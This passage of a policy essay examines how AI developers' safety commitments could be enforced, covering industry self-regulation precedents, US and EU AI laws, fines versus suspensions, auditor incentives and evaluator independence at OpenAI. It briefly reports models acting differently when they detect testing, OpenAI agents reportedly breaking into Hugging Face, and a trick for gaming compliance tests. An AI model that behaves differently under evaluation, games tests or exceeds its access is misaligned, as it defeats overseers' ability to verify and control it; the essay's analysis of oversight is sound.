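Later estimates, which try to correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't, put members' toxic emissions about 16 per cent above those of comparable plants. But they also suggest that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. A voluntary code may be quite good at helping companies do what is already in their interest. For an AI developer, testing a product before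 customers use it may be like preventing explosions, but slowing down while rivals continue is more like cutting pollution, because the developer bears the burden and everyone else shares the benefit.

### What outside certification changed

According to Quality Digest, the association later required its members to obtain third-party certification for their headquarters and plants, and to report performance data for publication. The requirements took effect in 2005, which gave researchers a chance to see what an audit adds to a pledge.

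Third-party certification seems to have added little to voluntary pledges. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results count against the idea that a pledge works once somebody independent checks it, but they don't prove that certification had no effect, especially on accidents, which are rare.

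The most likely reason is that the certifiers checked whether a company's management system met the programme's standard, and a plant can have excellent procedures and still emit a lot. An AI auditor who confirms that a company followed its own safety process could make the same mistake. It would be more useful to check a result, such as how much computing power went into a training run, and to attach a penalty to it.

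In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later concluded more broadly that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that they also seem to need clear and impartial checks. He adds that, according to a government report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The results on certification make that hard to accept, at least for emissions and accidents.

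### Why nuclear operators may have done better

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced people, many of them from other operators, to inspect each plant. It is a private body and can't close a reactor, but the federal licensing authority, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can.

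Self-regulation and legal penalties have sometimes worked together in the US nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) normally keeps its findings confidential, but King and Lenox report that it twice chose to show an assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC then carried out inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored INPO therefore risked losing all the revenue from a plant. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and whose 1994 study credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

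The threat of penalties from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not be the only reason self-regulation worked better among nuclear operators than among chemical companies. There were far fewer nuclear operators, so they could monitor each other more easily. Regulation also shielded them from competition, so an operator that spent an extra month on safety didn't lose its customers to a faster rival. And the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body.

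AI developers are few, like the nuclear operators, but they compete at least as hard as the chemical companies. If INPO worked because of a lack of competition, copying its peer inspections would do little for AI. But if it worked mainly because a licensing authority stood behind it, an AI inspector needs similar backing. Two industries aren't enough to settle which explanation is right, though the theory of the race supports the second, because developers competing for a large prize have little to lose by ignoring peer pressure.

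Lenox's 2004 review, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. AI developers share this problem with both industries. One company's accident can bring public anger and new laws down on all of them. Each company therefore has a reason to want everyone to behave well, but would still prefer the others to pay for self-regulation.

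### What the AI laws require

As of December 2026, no American law requires a licence to train or release an advanced AI model. The main laws require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and, in some cases, admit auditors. The table compares three of these laws with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July.

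| | Who is bound | Who checks | Maximum fine | Can anyone stop training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | The Commission can require a model's withdrawal from the EU market |
| **California SB 53** | Developers of the largest models, with most duties for those with revenue above $500 million | State officials, with no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation | No |
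| **New York RAISE Act** | Large developers, from January 2027 | An office within the state's financial regulator | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Neither needs advance approval |
| **FRONTIER Act (proposed)** | Developers of the largest models, with more duties for bigger companies | Outside auditors and licensed verifiers | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend either if catastrophe is imminent |

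Illinois goes further than California on checking, since its SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. In 2025, California legislators introduced SB 813, which proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers who volunteered, and AB 1405, which proposed a public register of AI auditors.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act turn some voluntary pledges into legal duties. A large developer must write and publish its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, and breaking that plan is an offence. The plan resembles the pledge in Han and colleagues' model, except that a developer can't refuse to make one.

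However, the developer can rewrite its plan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a company 30 days after a significant change to publish its reasons. A company could therefore remove a planned delay before its next training run, start training and explain itself a month later. The bill would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for the plans, but the pace of research isn't among the subjects they have to cover. Penalties may also make promises vaguer, because a company that faces a fine for missing a date will probably stop publishing dates.

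The FRONTIER Act sets stricter requirements for bigger companies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer needs an annual audit if its revenue exceeds $50 million and it spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending must also hire a licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

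The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, its release or its use inside the company. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

This would be a real but narrow power to stop a developer. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system escaping control, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Breaking a promise to slow down wouldn't meet this definition unless the developer's model was also about to cause such harm. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have tools it could use earlier, while a company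 still has time to fix gaps in its safeguards.

The bill would also take away some existing powers. It would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, and it is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The emergency order would become the only way the federal government could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could perhaps still use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in the summer, but only for other reasons.

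None of this is likely to take effect soon. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Other proposals go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) lists a bill that would require companies to maintain a way to shut their systems down, and a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban "superintelligence" permanently. Someone would still have to decide which systems a ban covered, though not whether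 each company's safety plan was adequate.

### Eleven days' turnover

The EU's maximum fine could exceed a billion euros for a large company, but at 3 per cent of annual turnover it equals only about eleven days' turnover. If the chance of detection and punishment is 25 per cent, the expected penalty is less than three days' turnover.

American fines are even smaller relative to the biggest companies' revenue. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation that lasted a year could cost it $365 million, or less than three days' revenue. Defying an emergency order for 90 days could cost $900 million, or nearly seven days' revenue. But wilful defiance would also be a crime, and executives may fear prosecution more than a fine that the company pays.

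Whether a maximum fine of eleven days' turnover is enough to deter a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rule. In Li Gan's model of competing developers, a month's lag reduces a developer's expected value by about 2.5 per cent. If a month's lead adds the same amount, and investors value the company at 20 times its annual turnover, the lead is worth half a year's turnover, or about 183 days. A company that broke the rule to gain that lead would still be better off by about 172 days' turnover after paying the maximum fine.

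These figures are invented, and a slower-growing company would gain less. But even if investors valued it at only twice its turnover, the month would be worth 18 days' turnover, which is still more than the fine. With a 25 per cent chance of punishment, the fine would have to be 73 days' turnover to cancel that gain. For the company worth 20 times its turnover, it would have to be two years' turnover.

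A suspension works differently because it takes away the lead. If an authority stops work for 90 days at a company that was one month ahead, the company ends up two months behind. The table compares the two sanctions for the company worth 20 times its turnover. It shows the average gain or loss from breaking the rule, in days of turnover, assuming the company can keep selling its existing models throughout.

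| Chance of punishment | Fine of 3% of turnover | Suspension for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | +181 | +128 |
| **25%** | +180 | +46 |
| **50%** | +177 | −91 |
| **100%** | +172 | −365 |

The suspension makes cheating unprofitable once the chance of punishment is above one in three. With the fine, cheating would be profitable even if detection were certain. The suspension's threshold doesn't depend on how highly investors value the company, because the gain it hopes for from a lead and the loss it risks from a delay both grow with its value.

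The calculation treats every month of lead or lag as equally valuable. If a one-month lead were decisive, a suspension would have to begin before the company could use that lead. The calculation also assumes that rivals keep working during the suspension. If the authority suspended the whole industry after one company's breach, that company would keep its lead.

### What a licence adds to the power to suspend

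The FRONTIER Act lets a company train and release a model unless the Secretary steps in, whereas a licensing system requires it to get an authority's approval before it starts. The difference matters most when the authority is slow or has too little evidence, because a developer who needs a licence then has to wait, while one under the Act can go ahead.

Han and colleagues make a similar point by comparing AI with vaccines. A company that wins a race to develop a vaccine earns nothing until the authorities approve the vaccine, so it must be able to show that it followed the safety procedures. The winner of an AI race can usually release its product and profit from it without such approval. A licence would make AI more like vaccines, because each developer's reward would depend on satisfying the authority as well as on finishing first.

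A licence could also make breaches easier to find and prove. A developer would have to declare a large training run to get permission, and any run without permission would be unlawful, whatever its purpose. The authority would only have to show that the run took place, whereas to fine a company for unsafe work it has to show that the work was unsafe, which may take months of argument between experts.

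The most useful licence for restraining rival developers would carry a condition that outsiders can check, such as a cap on the computing power used for capability research. All developers would know that any of them could lose permission to continue if they breached it.

Requiring a licence to release models would slow the race less than requiring one to train them, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. But a training licence is more intrusive, because the authority has to review research that may never lead to a product.

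The FRONTIER Act creates a licence that the government can withdraw, but verifiers hold it, not developers. A verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This should make verifiers more careful, but it puts no direct pressure on developers, who could hire another verifier if theirs lost its licence.

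### The case against licensing

A licence may protect large companies from competition. Han and colleagues note the worry that heavy regulation makes it hard for start-ups to enter a market and leaves a few big companies in control. If applying for a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it on the application, while one with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. According to WLRN, President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. A sceptic could answer that the regulation they call for may ruin their smaller competitors instead.

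Size thresholds solve much of this problem. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and for them $20 million a year is a modest cost. But a growing company might stay just below the threshold to avoid the extra duties. The exemption also can't be too generous, because a dangerous model is as much of a threat from a newcomer as from an established company.

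A more serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to judge reliably whether an advanced model is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that OpenAI's proposed federal framework depends on severe-risk evaluations and outside audits for which methods don't yet exist. A licensing authority would have the same problem, with more at stake in each decision.

Suppose that 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that the authority's tests catch 80 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly fail 10 per cent of the safe ones. For every 100 models, the authority would block four dangerous ones and nine or ten safe ones, and let one dangerous one through. About 70 per cent of the models it blocked would be safe. Blocking that many safe models may be justified if a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe. If a dangerous model would only embarrass its developer, the authority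 would be holding back useful products for little benefit.

This objection is weaker against a limit on computing power, but such a limit can become outdated. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the government could raise this number by regulation, but the bill does not give it the power to lower the number. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it. A licensing law could let the authority raise or lower its threshold, though companies would then be less certain about the rules.

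Developers might also move abroad to avoid a law, but moving helps them less when the law applies to everyone who sells in a market. The EU AI Act binds American companies that offer their models in Europe, so a company can't escape it by moving its headquarters. It could escape by giving up its European customers, which would be expensive, or by releasing its models there later.

Training is easier to move abroad than sales. A company could rent chips in a country without a licensing law, train its model there and apply only for permission to sell it at home. To prevent this, the licence would have to cover models trained anywhere, and the authority would need access to records and data centres abroad. The company would still have to find enough chips and electricity abroad, and leave its most valuable secrets in a country whose government might want them.

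## Who makes sure that the overseer reports and punishes?

A penalty deters a developer only if somebody detects the breach, reports it and acts on the report. Suppose an overseer detects 80 per cent of breaches but reports only half of those, and the authorities punish half of the breaches it reports. A developer that breaks its promise then has a 20 per cent chance of being punished. In the two-developer game, the fine would have to exceed 5 to make joint restraint an equilibrium, and 10 to make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If every detected breach were reported and punished, fines above 1.25 and 2.5 would be enough.

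Rivals will discount an overseer's certificates if they suspect it of hiding what it finds. A second overseer could watch the first, but then someone would have to watch the second. This chain can end with people who have their own reasons to want the truth, like the owners of wealth who sat in Parliament after 1688. It can also end if the overseer gains more from telling the truth than from hiding it, and the best evidence on how to arrange that comes from factories in India.

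### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They moved 233 factories, chosen at random, to a new system and left 240 under the old one.

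Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were instead assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories, a step Duflo and colleagues call back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors largely made up their reports. They reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent, and many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from better auditors.

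The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest factories accounted for most of the drop. Those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory, for extreme violations. Honest audits therefore worked partly because the regulator was prepared to punish the violations they revealed.

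All the factories in the new system got random assignment, pooled payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. A government that copied only the pooled payment might not get the same results.

### How much of this carries over to AI?

The payment rules would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their spending on computing power, and an authority could pay evaluators from that fund and decide which company each one examines. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because there are few qualified evaluators and some know one company's systems much better than another's.

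The back-checks are the main difficulty. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the readings, but two competent teams may disagree about whether an AI model is safe, with no known answer to check against. Earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its list of assessments, *Scheming research*. Anthropic's system card, a published account of the model's tests, explains that the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without a great deal more work. Apollo's refusal was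 honest, but it left rival developers without a verdict to rely on.

Companies can also exploit the way a test works. Suppose a rule requires a model to answer correctly at least 70 per cent of the time in each of two languages. One model scores 95 and 50 per cent, and another scores 50 and 95, so both break the rule. A company that sends each question to one of the two at random will average 72.5 per cent in both languages and pass. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that whenever a mixture of non-compliant systems would pass, a regulator that sees only test results cannot deter every offender without also driving out honest companies. In the language example, raising the standard could close the loophole, but it would also exclude a compliant model that scored 72.5 per cent in both languages.

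A cap on computing power avoids that trick, because the average of two amounts above a limit is also above it. The amount of computing power used and the date a training run began also have right answers that a second team can check. The Gujarat results therefore apply best to promises about speed, and less well to claims that a model is safe.

An authority could test the evaluators of safety claims by hiding known faults in the material they examine. If it planted 20 records of a model disobeying instructions and an evaluator reported 14, the authority could roughly estimate that the evaluator catches 70 per cent of such cases. But planted faults resemble ones people already know about, so an evaluator that finds them all could still miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

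### Why a bounty for violations can backfire

Paying auditors for each violation they find can fail to make them diligent, as *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows. In its model, the government wants AI companies to be audited well but can't tell diligent auditors from lax ones. A diligent auditor catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies, while a lax one catches none. But the diligent auditor spends more on staff and tools, which leaves it 1 unit worse off than a lax one. The companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how careful to be.

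At intermediate levels of risk, a company does best to be safe if its auditor is diligent and to cut corners if its auditor is lax. A diligent auditor therefore finds nothing wrong and earns no bounty, so auditors learn to be lax and companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty wouldn't help, since there would still be nothing to catch.

The proposed remedy is to pay every auditor, and take the money back if the government discovers that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. Bova et al. call these "vigilant incentives". With a payment of 1.2, the auditor's earnings are as follows when companies adjust to the auditor they face:

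| | Diligent auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounty for each unsafe company caught** | −1 | 0 |
| **Payment withdrawn after a miss** | 0.2 | 0 |

The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of diligence. Combining the two schemes is risky because, in the model, paying even a fifth of the money as bounties destroys the benefit.

The argument depends on companies knowing how diligent their auditor is. If they didn't know, some would take a chance and get caught, so a bounty might keep some auditors diligent, but only while some companies kept cheating. The remedy depends on the government finding out about missed violations by other means. A public accident caused by an unsafe system would reveal some, but an auditor's failure to notice a secret training run would be much harder to discover unless the government did its own back-checks. Bova et al. also find that the scheme works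 less well with about ten AI companies than with 50, and the frontier has fewer than ten.

Reputation can reward auditors for exposing wrongdoing, much as a bounty would. Bova et al. warn against rating auditors by how much wrongdoing they expose, because auditors could then be tempted to exaggerate and would earn little credit for keeping a company honest. Journalists and donors may already rate auditors this way, since a report of a serious failure attracts far more attention than a report that a company kept its word.

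### Good paperwork and poor safety

Even a conscientious auditor achieves little if the company decides what the auditor can see. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system to a business customer. The seller chooses how much documentation to provide and how much to spend on preventing harm. Buyers insist on a minimum amount of documentation. Anything beyond that costs money and creates evidence that a regulator could use against the seller, so the seller provides exactly the minimum.

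The customer itself could look for evidence of harm, but this is worthwhile only if it can act on what it finds, such as by demanding compensation or switching to another supplier. If switching is expensive, the customer stops looking. The seller then faces less risk of punishment and spends less on prevention.

In the paper's example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the seller does nothing, and each 0.1 of effort lowers it by 10 percentage points.

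| | Documentation | Effort to prevent harm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switching is hard, no independent audit** | 0.2 | 0.23 | 37% |
| **Switching is easier, no independent audit** | 0.2 | 0.33 | 27% |
| **Switching is easier, strong independent audit** | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0% |

The documentation is the same in every row, so someone judging the seller by its paperwork couldn't tell the safest case from the most dangerous. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance". Similarly, when outsiders certified the management systems of American chemical plants, emissions didn't discernibly fall.

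With the minimum documentation, a harm has only about an 18 per cent chance of producing usable evidence. By the paper's formulas, raising that chance to 60 per cent would lead the seller to prevent all the harm, even if its customer could never leave. Burnat and Davidson therefore consider independent audit rights the strongest single remedy. They also propose making it easier to switch suppliers, requiring companies to report incidents, and making sellers pay for harm even if no one can document how it happened.

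The paper warns that audits can become ceremonial too, because the auditor and the company both benefit from appearing rigorous. Such an audit would add almost nothing to the 18 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, and the model contains no rival developers, so it doesn't show how competition would change the result. Liability for harm is a poor remedy for catastrophes, since a company can't pay for a disaster that destroys it.

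### Who pays the evaluators?

The AI companies' main evaluators are small. METR, a non-profit, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). That summer it investigated how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the software company Hugging Face. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for this work.

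Other evaluators depend more directly on the companies. Anthropic is paying Faculty, a business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards from the inside. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work, and thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI has compensated assessors with money or cheap computing power, and says the payment never depends on whether their findings are favourable. This rules out the crudest pressure, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient, as the Gujarat auditors did.

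Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what would happen to an auditor after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which helped draft the FRONTIER Act, worries that evaluators who rely on the big companies for revenue will start "rubber-stamping". He prefers that governments license evaluators, as the bill would. But a developer that still chose and paid its own evaluator could look for the most lenient licensed one.

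Donations avoid this conflict but may create others. A small organisation that depends on a few donors may hesitate to contradict them if they have strong views about AI. Evaluators may also hope to work for an AI company one day, or to sell their organisation to one. According to a report in The Information, relayed by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Its refusal is a good sign, but most people in its position would remember that another offer might come.

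### What the evaluators could see and say

OpenAI has controlled much of what outside testers publish. It told a Future of Life Institute survey, *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), that testers needed its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests and that it had the final say over what appeared in its system cards.

A trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026 gave evaluators much deeper access on similar terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but always had an escort and used OpenAI's computers. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't reveal what it had removed, according to CNA's *External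 evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Companies have a legitimate reason for such rules, since an evaluator who moves to a rival could take secrets along. But readers who don't know whether a company has cut anything from a report can't tell whether the evaluator found no problems or the company removed them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

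Both men linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned that the company was losing its ability to monitor how AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said the dismissals were a warning to other employees not to raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups.

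OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working with them. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

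OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may well have to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the case. But the dismissals could weaken outside oversight even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Evaluators often learn from employees where to look, and employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

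Clear written rules on what staff may discuss with an evaluator would help, as would an outside body to hear disputes. The law offers only partial protection. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't cover conversations with a private evaluator.

### The contracts that followed

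On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two months earlier, Altman had endorsed Anthropic's promise of employee-like access.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models try to undermine their training or safeguards | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
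| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| **Transluce** | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Findings, but not results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

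Apollo is sending six people for four months, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, according to its post *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR had proposed a broader study of misbehaviour than OpenAI agreed to. A second METR project, on monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer trial in one important respect. OpenAI can remove information from Apollo's reports if it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how the cuts affect its conclusions, so readers can judge how far to trust the rest. Apollo considers this right to explain its limits essential.

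OpenAI keeps considerable control over what Apollo learns from its staff. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The assessors also have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

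Under these rules, an employee who wanted to report a hidden training run would have to do it with OpenAI's knowledge, and few would try. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. That is a fair defence of the contracts' short length, since they are the first between organisations still learning how to work together. It is weaker as a defence of the rules on speaking to staff, because Apollo could keep a source's name secret without risking OpenAI's technical secrets.

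thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may well reveal dangerous behaviour in its models, but a rival that wanted to know whether OpenAI had delayed a training run as promised would learn nothing from them.

### Will a regulator punish the company?

A public regulator can investigate a company without its permission, but may choose not to use its powers. Economists call this regulatory capture when the regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Capture doesn't require bribes. Bova et al. note that the people qualified to regulate an industry have often worked in it, and may share its view of the risks. A company that expects an enormous prize for being first can also offer officials more than any government pays.

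American aviation shows how a regulator that depends on an industry's expertise can be captured by it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed Boeing's own employees to do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee's 2020 report described conflicts of interest in this arrangement, and cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. An AI regulator would be under similar pressure to rely on developers, because they employ most of the people who understand the newest models.

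Having many private auditors protects against capture only if somebody other than the company being audited assigns them. Bova et al. suggest that a market with many auditors would be harder to capture than a single regulator, since a company would have to win over most of them, but a company that chooses its own auditor has to win over only that one.

Governments can also end the oversight they set up. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A developer that had slowed down because it trusted the order to bind its rivals would have immediately lost that assurance.

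Even a stable and honest government may hesitate to punish a company it depends on. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted serious failures to prevent money laundering and paid $1.9 billion, but the US Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution. A 2016 report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that senior officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to bring charges, partly because they feared that charges would harm the financial system. An American president might fear that suspending the country's leading AI developer would let China take the lead. Bova et al. expect large economies to be reluctant to enforce rules that would reduce their lead over a rival.

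This matters most for suspensions, potentially the strongest deterrent. In the earlier calculation, a 90-day suspension made cheating unprofitable only if the chance of punishment was above one in three. If officials were willing to suspend a leading company in only a quarter of proven cases, cheating would still be profitable even if they detected every breach. A milder sanction may therefore deter more if officials are more likely to impose it. A penalty of 10 with a 10 per cent chance of being imposed gives an expected penalty of 1, while a penalty of 4 with a 60 per cent chance gives 2.4.

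Having more than one enforcer also helps. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. The suit shows that a state can be willing to act against one of its most valuable companies while Washington relies on voluntary commitments. It doesn't yet show that a state can win, or that a court would impose a penalty large enough to matter.

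### What makes a regulator's promise last

*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compares telephone companies in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines to study what makes regulatory promises durable. A telephone company has to spend heavily on a network before it earns anything, and it can't take the network away if the government later forces its prices down. It will invest only if it believes the government will keep its word.

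Levy and Spiller found that many kinds of regulation could work if rules limited the regulator's discretion, those rules were hard to change, and an institution such as an independent court enforced both the limits on discretion and the limits on changing the rules.

Jamaica achieved this with a contract. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, a commission with broad discretion kept telephone prices low, investment suffered, and the government eventually took over the telephone company. When Jamaica privatised it again in the late 1980s, the new licence guaranteed a return of 17.5 to 20 per cent on shareholders' money. The company could defend this guarantee in court, with a final appeal to the Privy Council in London, which no Jamaican government controlled. Britain also put its limits on telephone prices in the company's licence. Parliament could easily have changed an ordinary law, but the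 regulator couldn't alter the licence without the company's consent or an inquiry by a separate competition body.

These safeguards protected companies from a government that might treat them too harshly, but an AI developer that holds back also needs protection from a government that is too lenient with its rivals. A law based on the same principles could help by setting the penalty for each kind of breach in advance, requiring a new vote of the legislature to waive a penalty, and letting a court order the regulator to act.

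The court's role would be the hardest to secure in the United States. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Congress can make exceptions by giving an agency clear instructions. An AI law could require the regulator to impose the scheduled penalty within, say, 30 days of a confirmed breach, and let rival developers sue if it didn't. Rivals have the money and the motive to sue, but they would also have a motive to make false accusations, so they should be able to sue only after an independent inspector has confirmed the breach.

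### Independence and accountability

An overseer that politicians can dismiss at will may go easy on a company they favour. Fixed terms and a guaranteed budget make this less likely but are not always enough. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended, although the law creating the commission allowed removal only for specified causes such as neglect of duty.

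But an overseer that nobody can dismiss may be captured or wrong, with no one able to correct it. Halting a leading AI company would affect national security and a large part of the economy, so voters can reasonably want someone they elected to answer for that decision.

Establishing the facts requires more independence than deciding on penalties. The inspectors who determine whether a developer kept to a limit should have the strongest protection, including the right to publish their verdict without anyone's approval, because no elected official has a legitimate interest in changing the number of chips an inspector counted. Elected officials can have more influence over penalties, provided they must publicly explain any decision to waive one. A waiver would still weaken deterrence, but rivals would know about it and could stop relying on the developer's promise.

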